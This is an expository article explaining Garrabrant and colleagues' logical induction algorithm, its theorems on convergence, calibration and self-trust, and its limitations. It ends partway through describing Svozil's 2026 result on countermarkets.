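The amount Budgeter cuts from an order can depend on today's prices, which MarketMaker hasn't yet set. Budgeter therefore writes the cut into the order as a formula, using only the operations that trading strategies allow. The reduced order is still a continuous function of the prices, as MarketMaker requires.

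The deductive process affects the market through Budgeter, since MarketMaker doesn't consult it. Once the process has ruled out a world, losses there no longer count against a trader's budget. For example, the trader that buys "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day is never down by more than $4.50 if the process releases the sentence on day 10. Budgeter therefore never changes the trader's orders if the budget is $5. If the budget is $4, the trader reaches its limit on day 8 and stops with eight shares. The shares turn out to be worth $8, so the trader's total gain is $4.

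No single budget is enough for every trader, because the proof could come much later than day 10. But by definition, a trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses. If the budget b is larger than that limit, Budgeter doesn't change the trader's trades.

### TradingFirm

TradingFirm, the third subroutine, combines every efficient trader with every possible budget. It first needs a list of the efficient traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a standard trick, pairing every program with every polynomial and running the program on day n for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid trading strategy by then, it makes no trade. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

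The kth trader in the list starts trading on day k. TradingFirm runs a separate copy of it for each budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and gives each copy a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. For example, the third trader's copy with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/256. TradingFirm's strategy is the weighted sum of all the copies' orders.

The program can compute the sum in finite time even though there are infinitely many copies. On day n, only the first n traders have started, and the program can calculate an upper limit on how much each of them could have lost so far. A trader's copies with budgets above that limit all place the same orders, so the program can treat them as one copy with their combined weight.

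The weights also limit TradingFirm's losses. A copy with a budget of b dollars adds at most b × 2<sup>−k−b</sup> dollars to the loss. Over all traders and budgets, these amounts add up to $2, so TradingFirm never loses more than $2 in any plausible world.

This means other traders' losses can't cancel out a successful trader's gains. Suppose the third trader exploits the market and never loses as much as $5. When it is $25,600 ahead in some plausible world, its $5 copy contributes $100 to TradingFirm. All the other copies together lose at most $2, so TradingFirm is at least $98 ahead. TradingFirm's gains therefore grow without limit as the trader's do. The trades a trader misses before its starting day make only a fixed difference, so they don't affect this conclusion.

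### The full algorithm and its proof

On each day n, the program does two things:

1. TradingFirm takes the prices from days 1 to n − 1 and writes a trading strategy for day n.
2. MarketMaker takes this strategy and the earlier prices, and finds the prices for day n.

Only the first step involves the traders' programs and the deductive process, and it doesn't need today's prices.

If any efficient trader exploited the resulting market, TradingFirm would exploit it too. But TradingFirm can't, because MarketMaker sets each day's prices to counter TradingFirm's trades, so that its gains never exceed $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market, which makes it a logical inductor.

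Since TradingFirm never gains more than $1 and its other copies together never lose more than $2, the copy of trader k with budget b can't gain more than 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars in any plausible world. With a $5 budget, this limit is $768 for the third trader and about $100 million for the twentieth. Every trader's profit is therefore limited, as the logical induction criterion requires, but for a given budget the limit doubles with each place down the list. The program lists traders in an arbitrary order, so an obvious trading strategy could come very late.

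MarketMaker's blind search through lists of fractions is one reason the program is so slow.

### Why trading strategies must be continuous

The fixed point argument fails if a trader's orders can jump as the price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader could buy one share of it when the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise.

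| Price | Is the sentence true? | Trade | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | yes | buys one share | 60 cents |
| 49 cents | yes | buys one share | 51 cents |
| 50 cents | no | sells one share | 50 cents |
| 60 cents | no | sells one share | 60 cents |

The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. The price-adjustment map sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero, so it has no fixed point. If the definition allowed this trader, no market that prices such a sentence every day could be a logical inductor.

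A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. Suppose it buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one share at 51 cents or more, and orders 100(0.5 − p) shares in between, where p is the price in dollars. As the price rises, its order falls steadily from buying one share to selling one. At exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false and its shares are overpriced by 50 cents, but the trader doesn't buy or sell any. If MarketMaker faced only this trader on day 10, it would have to set the price within about 0.002 cents of 50 cents.

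Another trader could change from buying to selling over a narrower range, such as a thousandth of a cent. This would force the price even closer to 50 cents, but there would still be a price at which the trader orders nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as meaning that each trader can see the prices, but not accurately enough to react to arbitrarily small differences. They argue that some restriction like this is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about its own prices. Continuity limits the traders very little, since a continuous strategy can approximate a sudden switch as closely as they like.

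Vovk and colleagues had analysed almost the same problem in 2005, using an example from the statistician Philip Dawid in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in this example. The defensive forecasts approach one half. They are still wrong every time, but an observer who can measure them only with limited precision can't tell which side of one half they are on.

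Garrabrant and colleagues suggest another way to deal with jumps, which is to let a trader accept a range of orders at a single price. At exactly 50 cents, the trader that switches there could then accept any order from buying one share to selling one. This range includes the option not to trade, so 50 cents would be a stable price.

A forecaster can also choose at random between two nearby forecasts, one at which the test would buy and one at which it would sell, with the odds set so that the average order is zero. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that this randomized method follows from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in the test. Perdomo and Recht use the randomized method to forecast ranges of outcomes.

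In their version, though, the outcome may depend on the odds but not on which forecast the forecaster draws. The sentence about its own price breaks this condition. If a market chose at random between 49.9 and 50.1 cents, the sentence would be true at the lower price and false at the higher one. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above it would still gain about 50 cents each time.

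## What does resistance to exploitation guarantee?

The logical induction criterion only rules out certain trading profits, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems about good reasoning from it. Most of the proofs use the same argument. Suppose an efficient program can describe some pattern in the truths of logic, and the prices keep missing it by at least 5 cents. A trader can then bet on the pattern whenever the prices miss it, and gain without limit. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices can miss the pattern by that much on only finitely many days. Most of the detail in each proof is in designing the trader, which must limit its losses and keep its orders continuous.

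In the comments under Yuan's post, co-author Tsvi Benson-Tilsen applied the argument to human insight. If mathematicians have a reliable way of guessing which statements are true, and a polynomial-time program could imitate it, then some trader uses that program, so the prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. The mathematician Mike Shulman found a related claim about analogies interesting, but doubted that many real analogies consist of two lists of sentences that an efficient program can match one for one.

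### The limit and the diagonal

Some of the theorems are about the limit of a single sentence's price. Others are about a list of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, … and the price of the nth sentence on day n. In a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, the first kind describes the limit of each row, and the second describes the diagonal.

Consider a market that prices every sentence at $0 until the deductive process releases it, and at $1 from then on. Suppose every φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem that the process releases on day 10<sup>n</sup>. The diagonal prices are in bold.

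| Sentence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ<sub>1</sub> | **$0** | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| φ<sub>2</sub> | $0 | **$0** | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| φ<sub>3</sub> | $0 | $0 | **$0** | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Every limit is correct and every diagonal price is wrong. This market only records proofs, whereas a good reasoner should anticipate them.

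The choice of the nth sentence on the nth day is fairly arbitrary. If an efficient program can list the sentences, another can list the even-numbered ones and a third the odd-numbered ones. A diagonal theorem applies to both shorter lists, so it covers two new sentences a day. The same method works for any polynomial rate.

### Each price settles down

The convergence theorem concerns the limit. For every sentence φ, the price P<sub>n</sub>(φ) approaches some fixed value P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) as n grows.

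If a price never settled, then for some p and some ε > 0 it would fall below p − ε infinitely often and rise above p + ε infinitely often. If p were 50 cents and ε were 10 cents, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 40 cents, sell it when the price was above 60, and make at least 20 cents each time.

If the price stayed low for many days, this simple version of the trader might buy 10 shares before the price recovered, then 100 the next time, then 1,000. Every batch would make a profit, but the amount at risk would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore keep the trader's holdings between zero and one share. They also soften its thresholds to keep its orders continuous, so it starts buying at 45 cents and selling at 55. It still makes at least 10 cents on each round trip, and it is never down by more than 50 cents.

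The theorem doesn't bound how long a price takes to get close to its limit. A similar argument shows that the limits together form a coherent probability distribution.

### Theorems become credible before their proofs arrive

Provability induction describes P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>), the probability assigned on day n to the nth sentence of a sequence φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, …. Suppose a program can write down φ<sub>n</sub> in time polynomial in n. If the sentences are all theorems, P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 1 as n grows, and if they are all disprovable, it approaches 0.

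Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove that it does so for every input. The theory can still prove "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" for any particular n, because running the program on that input amounts to a proof. The sentence is short even if the run is very long. Even if the deductive process doesn't finish the run for input n until day 10<sup>n</sup>, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The time between that price and the proof therefore increases with n.

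If the diagonal price were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share on such a day, hold it until the process proved the sentence, and gain at least 5 cents. It could then do the same with the next underpriced sentence. It would hold at most one unsettled share at a time, so it would never risk more than $1. The trader would exploit the market even if the proofs took longer and longer to arrive, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline for gains.

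Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list of sentences to the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and the prices to the beliefs of G. H. Hardy, who checked the conjectures. After enough had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones before checking them.

The theorem also applies to programs that never stop. No general method can tell which programs stop, and the theory may be unable to prove that a particular program runs forever. But the theory can disprove "this program stops within 2<sup>n</sup> steps" for each n, because that is a false statement about a finite computation. The statement's price on day n therefore approaches zero as n grows. The same is true for any other computable function of n in place of 2<sup>n</sup>.

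A companion theorem, preemptive learning, connects the diagonal to later prices. Suppose the price of every φ<sub>n</sub> reaches at least 70 cents at some point on or after day n. Then the diagonal prices can't keep falling well short of 70 cents, since a trader could buy on day n and sell after the rise. In symbols,

lim inf P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) = lim inf sup<sub>m≥n</sub> P<sub>m</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>).

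Here "sup" is the highest price (or least upper bound) from day n onwards, and "lim inf" is the lowest level a sequence keeps returning to as n grows. A pattern the prices eventually follow must therefore already show up on the diagonal.

### Unpredictable sentences get the right frequency

Many lists mix true and false sentences that no efficient method can tell apart. For these lists, the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies gives the diagonal price, which is the price of the nth sentence on day n.

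Garrabrant and colleagues define "unpredictable" using weightings. A weighting gives each sentence in the list a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers must add up to infinity. Each number may depend continuously on the prices so far, and an efficient program must be able to write down its formula. A weighting that uses only 0 and 1 selects some of the sentences, such as every third one. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the theory settles every sentence and, for every such weighting, the weighted fraction of true sentences approaches p. This means no efficient method can select sentences that are true more often than the rest. For any efficiently listed pseudorandom sequence with frequency p, P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) approaches p.

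The digits of π are the standard example, but the positions matter. The nth digit can be computed in time polynomial in n, so the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n must approach $1 when the sentence is true and zero when it is false. A price of 10 cents is right only for digits much further out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that, in its usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61 and the fourth is far too large to write out. If the digits at these positions look random to efficient traders, which the theorem doesn't establish, the price of the nth sentence on day n is about 10 cents. Each sentence's price still goes to zero or $1 in the limit, because the sentence has a definite answer.

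The trader in the proof resembles the one that sold overpriced shares in the digits of π, but it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If the price is 6 cents infinitely often, it buys on those days. Its purchases form a weighting, so about 10% of the shares must pay out, and it gains about 4 cents a share on average. It may lose money at first, but its losses are limited because the fraction that pays out approaches 10%.

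Provability induction is a special case of this theorem, since a list that contains only theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

### Calibration and bias

A logical inductor is calibrated on average, when the nth sentence in a sequence is judged by its price on day n. Suppose the sequence is efficiently listed and the theory proves or disproves every sentence in it. Suppose also that we select the sentences whose prices on those days lie between a and b, with slightly softened edges. If we select infinitely many and the fraction that are true approaches a limit, that limit lies between a and b. If the fraction has no limit, it still keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it.

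In the second case, good prices can look like poor forecasts. Imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more sentences, where the sentences in a group are either all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even, with a different digit for each group. A sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents, and an extension of the frequency theorem shows that a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict. But the fraction of true sentences keeps swinging. If the fourth group is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the fifth group is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true. Someone who checked on most days would conclude that the 50-cent prices were poor forecasts. The extension considers only weightings that select sentences slowly enough for earlier ones to be settled first.

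Calibration alone is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80-cent sentences are true too rarely can add a few certainties at the same price to bring up the average. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias. For a weighting w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, …, the bias after n days is

[w<sub>1</sub>(P<sub>1</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub>) − t<sub>1</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) − t<sub>n</sub>)] / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>),

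where t<sub>i</sub> is 1 if φ<sub>i</sub> is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. For every weighting that traders could use, the bias keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, and if it approaches any limit, that limit is zero. If the prices stayed too low on average, a trader could spread a small purchase over a long run of the selected sentences, so that its profit depended on the average error and not on any one sentence.

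Resistance to exploitation guarantees that the bias approaches zero when there is good feedback, meaning that the selected sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to find out whether each one is true before the next one comes up. Suppose it takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps to settle the nth sentence. A weighting that selects only the sentences for days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on meets this condition. For example, the sentence for day 16 takes 65,536 steps, so a program can settle it by day 65,536, when the next one comes up.

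The trader in this proof bets a fixed fraction of its wealth each time. Say half the selected sentences are true but their shares cost 40 cents, and the trader starts with $1 and buys a tenth of a share for every dollar it has. Its wealth grows by 6% after a true sentence and shrinks by 4% after a false one. A true sentence and a false one together multiply its wealth by 1.06 × 0.96 = 1.0176, so its wealth doubles about every 80 bets, and it can never lose more than its first dollar.

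### Unproved sentences keep some probability

Non-dogmatism means that the limiting probability P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) is less than 1 if the theory doesn't prove φ, and greater than 0 if the theory doesn't disprove φ.

To see why, suppose the price of an undecidable sentence went to zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It could accumulate any number of shares while spending less than $1 in total. The sentence is true in some plausible world on every day, so the trader's best-case value would have no limit. The theorem rules out a price that stays at zero or approaches it, but allows a price of zero on a particular day.

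A refinement gives a lower bound that depends on how complicated the sentence is. If K(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a standard encoding, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) is at least C × 2<sup>−K(φ)</sup> for every φ that the theory doesn't disprove, where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences.

Another refinement covers infinite lists of axioms that a program can write out and that are consistent with the theory. For any such list, a logical inductor's limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is. A reasoner that treated each axiom as an independent coin toss would instead assign this a probability of 1/2<sup>n</sup>, which goes to zero as n grows.

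The consistency of Peano arithmetic shows how different the limit and the diagonal (the price on day n of the nth sentence in a sequence) can be. If the axioms are consistent, then by provability induction the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof of any length exists, so the limiting price of that general statement is strictly between zero and $1.

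### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

A logical inductor can also predict data. We add new symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>3</sub>, … to the language, each standing for one bit of an unknown sequence. The theory implies nothing about these symbols. For a finite string such as 01101, let P<sub>∞</sub>(01101) be the limiting price of the sentence "b<sub>1</sub> is false, b<sub>2</sub> is true, b<sub>3</sub> is true, b<sub>4</sub> is false and b<sub>5</sub> is true".

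The standard ideal for such predictions comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. The universal semimeasure M(σ) is the probability that a general-purpose computer's output begins with the string σ when its program is a series of random coin tosses. Strings with short programs get a high probability, since a particular 20-bit program comes up once in about a million tries. M is a "semimeasure" because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than the probability of the string so far. Apart from a limited error, M predicts as well as any computable method. No program can compute M exactly, but running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach it from below.

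Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P<sub>∞</sub> dominates M, meaning that there is a positive constant C such that

P<sub>∞</sub>(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

Suppose some string's price stayed below 1/200 of its M-value. A trader could approximate M from below, notice the gap and buy the string. Each dollar spent would have an M-weighted average payoff of at least $200, so at least one possible sequence would pay at least that much. If no constant C limited the gap, the trader could find ever larger gaps. It could bet smaller amounts on the larger gaps, keeping its total risk below $1 while its best-case gain grew without limit.

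A short program can print the alternating sequence 010101…, so M never falls below some positive number on the sequence's beginnings, and neither does P<sub>∞</sub>. Suppose the limiting price for "the sequence alternates for n bits" never falls below $0.001. Each time the next bit of the pattern has a conditional probability below 90%, this price falls by more than 10%. That can happen at most 65 times, because 0.9<sup>66</sup> is less than 0.001. At all other points in the sequence, the reasoner is at least 90% sure that the pattern will continue.

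The dominance is strict, since no constant makes M dominate P<sub>∞</sub>. P<sub>∞</sub> gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways to settle every sentence of arithmetic, while M gives that set probability zero. This is possible because P<sub>∞</sub> is even harder to compute than M. Each day's prices are computable, but they approach P<sub>∞</sub> from above and below at no known rate. The comparison therefore applies only to the limit and doesn't guarantee anything about predictions on a particular day.

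### Adding new axioms

The theorem on conditioning concerns the whole sequence of prices. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same formula to each day's prices but cap the result at 1. They need the cap because early prices can be badly inconsistent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

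If ψ is consistent with the theory, the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ as an extra axiom, so all the other theorems apply to them too. The result also holds if the reasoner adds a new axiom every day from an efficiently listed sequence, provided that the theory and all the added axioms are consistent together. Conditioning can therefore turn a logical inductor that assumes no axioms about numbers into one for Peano arithmetic.

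Traders can build conditional bets from ordinary shares. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the probability of φ given ψ is 40%. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, at no net cost.

| World | Value of the trade |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | 60 cents |
| ψ true, φ false | −40 cents |
| ψ false | nothing |

If ψ is true, this has the same value as buying φ for 40 cents, and if ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. Roughly, a trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original ones.

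### Knowing its own prices

A logical inductor is a program, so a theory that can describe programs can describe its prices. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … be an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, and let ψ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". The introspection theorem applies to any efficiently listed margins that shrink to zero. On days when the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is inside the range by more than the margin, the price of ψ<sub>n</sub> approaches $1. On days when it is outside by more than the margin, the price of ψ<sub>n</sub> approaches zero. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is closer to an edge of the range. The endpoints of the range can also vary from day to day and depend on the prices.

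Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a more general form of provability induction, in which the size of each bet can depend on the prices, rather than by constructing a new trader. In effect, a trader buys ψ<sub>n</sub> when the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is well inside the range, and computing the day's prices will eventually prove ψ<sub>n</sub> true.

The margins matter for sentences like "my price today is below 80 cents". The diagonal prices of these sentences approach 80 cents for the same reason that those of the 50-cent version approach 50 cents. By the theorem on bias, the fraction that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

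### Trusting its future prices

To describe what a reasoner expects of its later beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a future price in dollars, the expected value E<sub>n</sub>(X) is the average price on day n of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n". Let f(n) be a later day that a program can work out in time polynomial in f(n) itself. Then, along the diagonal,

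P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)),

where ≈ means that the difference goes to zero as n grows. A reasoner that prices the nth sentence at 30 cents shouldn't expect to price it at 50 cents later, since it should then raise the price already.

Satisfying this equation isn't enough to make a reasoner's future prices trustworthy. In their shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who is 50% sure of φ and certain that its later self will learn whether φ is true, then price it at zero if it is true and at $1 if it is false. The expected future price is 50 cents, as the equation requires, but the reasoner should not trust that future price at all.

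Self-trust rules this out. Informally, if the reasoner learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p. The exact theorem, which also concerns the diagonal, is

E<sub>n</sub>[1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × Ind<sub>δ<sub>n</sub></sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > p<sub>n</sub>)] ≳ p<sub>n</sub> × E<sub>n</sub>[Ind<sub>δ<sub>n</sub></sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > p<sub>n</sub>)].

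Here 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a softened threshold. It is 0 if the future price is at most p<sub>n</sub>, rises in a straight line between p<sub>n</sub> and p<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, and is 1 above that. ≳ means the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that goes to zero as n grows. The thresholds p<sub>n</sub> can depend on the prices, and the widths δ<sub>n</sub> can be any efficiently listed positive fractions.

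For example, suppose φ<sub>n</sub> costs 30 cents today, but the reasoner sees a 20% chance that it will later cost well over 95 cents. Then the reasoner must give a probability of at least about 19% that the price will rise that far and φ<sub>n</sub> is true, so it must consider φ<sub>n</sub> at least about 95% likely given that rise.

With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the reasoner learns that the price will be 50 cents or more, it can conclude that χ is false, however high the price is. It has an advantage over its future self because it knows the exact future price, which its future self can't take into account while setting that price. The softened threshold removes this advantage. The future price of χ will be extremely close to 50 cents, so the indicator will be close to zero even if the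 price is slightly above 50 cents. Both sides of the inequality then go to zero, and it holds.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such trust in a consistent theory's own proofs. A theory that could prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ could prove it for a contradiction. It would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing proof with high probability and allowing an error that shrinks but may never reach zero.

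If φ<sub>n</sub> is a contradiction every day, the left side of the inequality goes to zero, so the reasoner must become nearly certain that it won't give the contradiction a probability well above p on day f(n). This claim is about one finite computation, so the theory can prove or refute it by working through the program's steps. Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof of the general statement that no contradiction will ever appear, and self-trust doesn't require that proof.

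## What does resistance to exploitation leave unguaranteed?

The theorems about logical inductors concern limits and infinite lists of sentences. They put almost no constraint on any particular day's prices, and they don't specify a day by which the prices become good.

### Prices on a particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, someone could take a logical inductor and set every price to zero on day 23. On that day, the market treats "1+1=2" as certainly false. A trader could get a million shares of that sentence for nothing and make $1 million, but the criterion allows any finite profit, so the market is still a logical inductor.

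The proof turns a trader that exploits the ruined market into one that exploits the original market. The first trader's formulas may refer to prices on day 23, so we replace each of those references with zero. From day 24 onwards, the new trader places the same orders in the original market, at the same prices. The two traders' totals can therefore differ only by a limited amount, which comes from their gains and losses up to day 23. This difference can't stop gains from growing without limit or make limited losses unlimited, so the new trader exploits the original market. That is impossible if the original market is a logical inductor.

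A logical inductor can therefore misprice a single sentence on every day before it is settled. Let φ be "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is a 9". The deductive process will settle φ after finitely many days, and a logical inductor can price φ at 99 cents on all the days before that. Hacking's weakened form of coherence was open to the same objection. The logical induction criterion allows such prices even for a million digits at once, and rules them out only if the reasoner makes the mistake on infinitely many digits.

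How far someone can trust today's price for an unproved sentence therefore depends on which program set that price. Garrabrant and colleagues' program has a numerical limit on each trader's profit, but the limit is very loose. For example, the trader behind provability induction buys theorems priced below 95 cents, one at a time. Its copy with a $2 budget can trade freely. If this trader is 20th in the program's list, the limit on that copy's profit is 3 × 2<sup>22</sup> dollars, or about $12.6 million. At a profit of 5 cents a purchase, the market could underprice about 250 million theorems before the copy reached the limit, not counting those that come up while the trader is waiting for a proof.

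### No computable deadline

The price of every theorem approaches $1, but no program can work out in advance how long this will take. Suppose there were a computable function f that gave a deadline for each sentence φ and each margin ε. If φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). Garrabrant and colleagues show that we could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

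1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, φ is a theorem.
2. For the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the deadline on which the price of φ is still outside the margin. If there is one, φ isn't a theorem.

One of the searches must succeed. If φ is a theorem, it has a proof, which the first search will find. If it isn't, its price approaches some value below $1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that isn't a theorem. Say this value is 97 cents and the margin is 1/50. If φ were a theorem, its price would stay above 98 cents after the deadline. Since the price approaches 97 cents, it will eventually be below 98 cents after the deadline, and the second search will find this.

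No program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory like Peano arithmetic, so f can't be computable. If it were, we could use it to find out whether any given program stops, by checking whether "this program stops" is a theorem.

This result is less damaging to market models because it also applies to any computable method whose confidence approaches certainty for theorems and stays away from it for everything else. For example, a market that only records proofs has no computable deadline either.

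The lack of a deadline matters more for diagonal prices (the price of the nth sentence on day n), since the main advantage of a logical inductor is that it anticipates proofs. Provability induction guarantees that the diagonal prices of an efficiently listed sequence of theorems will eventually stay above 95 cents, but it doesn't give a date by which this happens. No date could hold for every logical inductor, because someone could replace an inductor's prices with nonsense until after that date and the result would still be a logical inductor. Any particular program presumably has some trade-off between how long it runs each day and how quickly its prices improve. Garrabrant and colleagues leave measuring this trade-off as an open problem.

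### The cost of a day's prices

The published algorithm is also extremely slow. Suppose the combined trading strategy mentions 50 sentences on some day. For each list of 50 prices that MarketMaker tries, it checks all 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) ways to assign true and false to the sentences. At a billion checks a second, this takes 13 days for a single list. Even if MarketMaker tried only prices in whole cents, there would be about 10<sup>100</sup> possible lists.

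Fifty short calculations can replace the 10<sup>15</sup> checks. MarketMaker allows every assignment of truth values, including impossible ones, so the strategy does best when each sentence it buys is true and each sentence it sells is false. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't need this shortcut because they only wanted to show that the search ends.

The same shortcut doesn't work for Budgeter, which considers only plausible worlds. Even checking whether such a world exists for a given set of sentences is a famous computer science problem with no known method that is fast in every case.

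Even with better programming, a logical inductor has to use more computing time than any of the traders it resists. Suppose a market's prices for day n could be computed in time polynomial in n. Then an efficient trader could compute them too. On each day it trades, it could compute the price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", use that price to work out whether the sentence is true, and buy one share if it is or sell one if it isn't. It would gain at least 50 cents each time, and by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading again, it would never risk more than $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so no logical inductor runs in polynomial time if the theory can describe its program.

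### Properties that the authors wanted and didn't get

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers have wanted from a reasoner with limited time. They prove versions of 12 of them, but not of efficiency or the other four.

Resistance to exploitation also doesn't guarantee a form of generalisation that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. It says that a reasoner's confidence in a true general statement should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more of its cases. A logical inductor doesn't have this property, because its price for a true but unprovable general statement, such as "this program never stops", has a limit below $1. No computable method can have both Gaifman's property and coherent beliefs in the limit. Such a method would approach certainty about every true sentence of arithmetic, including those of the form "for every x there is a y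 such that…", and no program can do that.

The other three gaps concern things that people seem able to do, at least to some extent.

Someone who needs a good probability for a particular digit of π can't tell the published algorithm to work on that digit. The algorithm runs every trader that has started, whether or not the trader's strategy has anything to do with π. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a second program that consults a partly trained logical inductor to decide what to compute next, an idea they describe as purely speculative. Savage's 1967 question of how to allow for the effort of thinking therefore remains open.

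**Reasoning from false premises.** In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain curves would lack a property called modularity. The theorem was proved the next year. In formal logic, everything follows from a falsehood, so "1=2" is now also a correct answer to what would follow if the theorem were false, though the answer about curves still seems better.

A logical inductor can give answers of the first kind through its conditional prices, at least until the deductive process refutes the premise. But the price of a false premise goes to zero, so the conditional price becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers. Suppose the premise ψ costs 0.001 cents. If "φ and ψ" costs 0.0002 cents, the probability of φ given ψ is 20%, and if it costs 0.0009 cents, the probability is 90%. A trader would gain very little by correcting an error that small. Garrabrant and colleagues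 expect the conditional prices to be reasonable if the refutation takes a long time, but they have no theorem that guarantees this. The same problem affects an agent that considers what would happen if it took an action its program will never choose.

**Inventing theories.** Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's equations long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. The old observations then counted strongly in favour of the new theory. In standard probability theory, a reasoner has every hypothesis in mind from the start, so it never gets a new one to test against old data. A logical inductor does get better at finding patterns in old data, but the published algorithm finds them by going through every possible program.

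This method is impractically slow for any pattern that takes a long program to describe. If the list ran through programs in order of length, about 10<sup>30</sup> would come before the first 100-bit program. One new trader starts each day, so that program would start trading after about 10<sup>30</sup> days. It would also begin with almost no influence on prices, because a trader's weight halves with each place down the list. A different system of weights would give later traders more influence, but the method would still try programs with no guide to which ones are useful.

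### Does every trader have a market that defeats it?

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves that no trading program can profit in every market. The proof considers a single asset whose price rises or falls by a fixed percentage each day. A trader is any program that takes the price history and always returns an exact fraction as the number of shares to hold, with a negative number for a short sale (a bet that the price will fall). For every such trader, there is a computable series of prices on which its total gain is zero until it takes a position and below zero from then on.

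We construct the prices by running the trader's program and moving the price against the trader's position. Suppose the price starts at $100 and moves by 10% a day, and the trader holds one share, then sells one short, then holds nothing.

| Trader's position | Price change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| holds one share | $100 to $90 | −$10 |
| one share short | $90 to $99 | −$9 |
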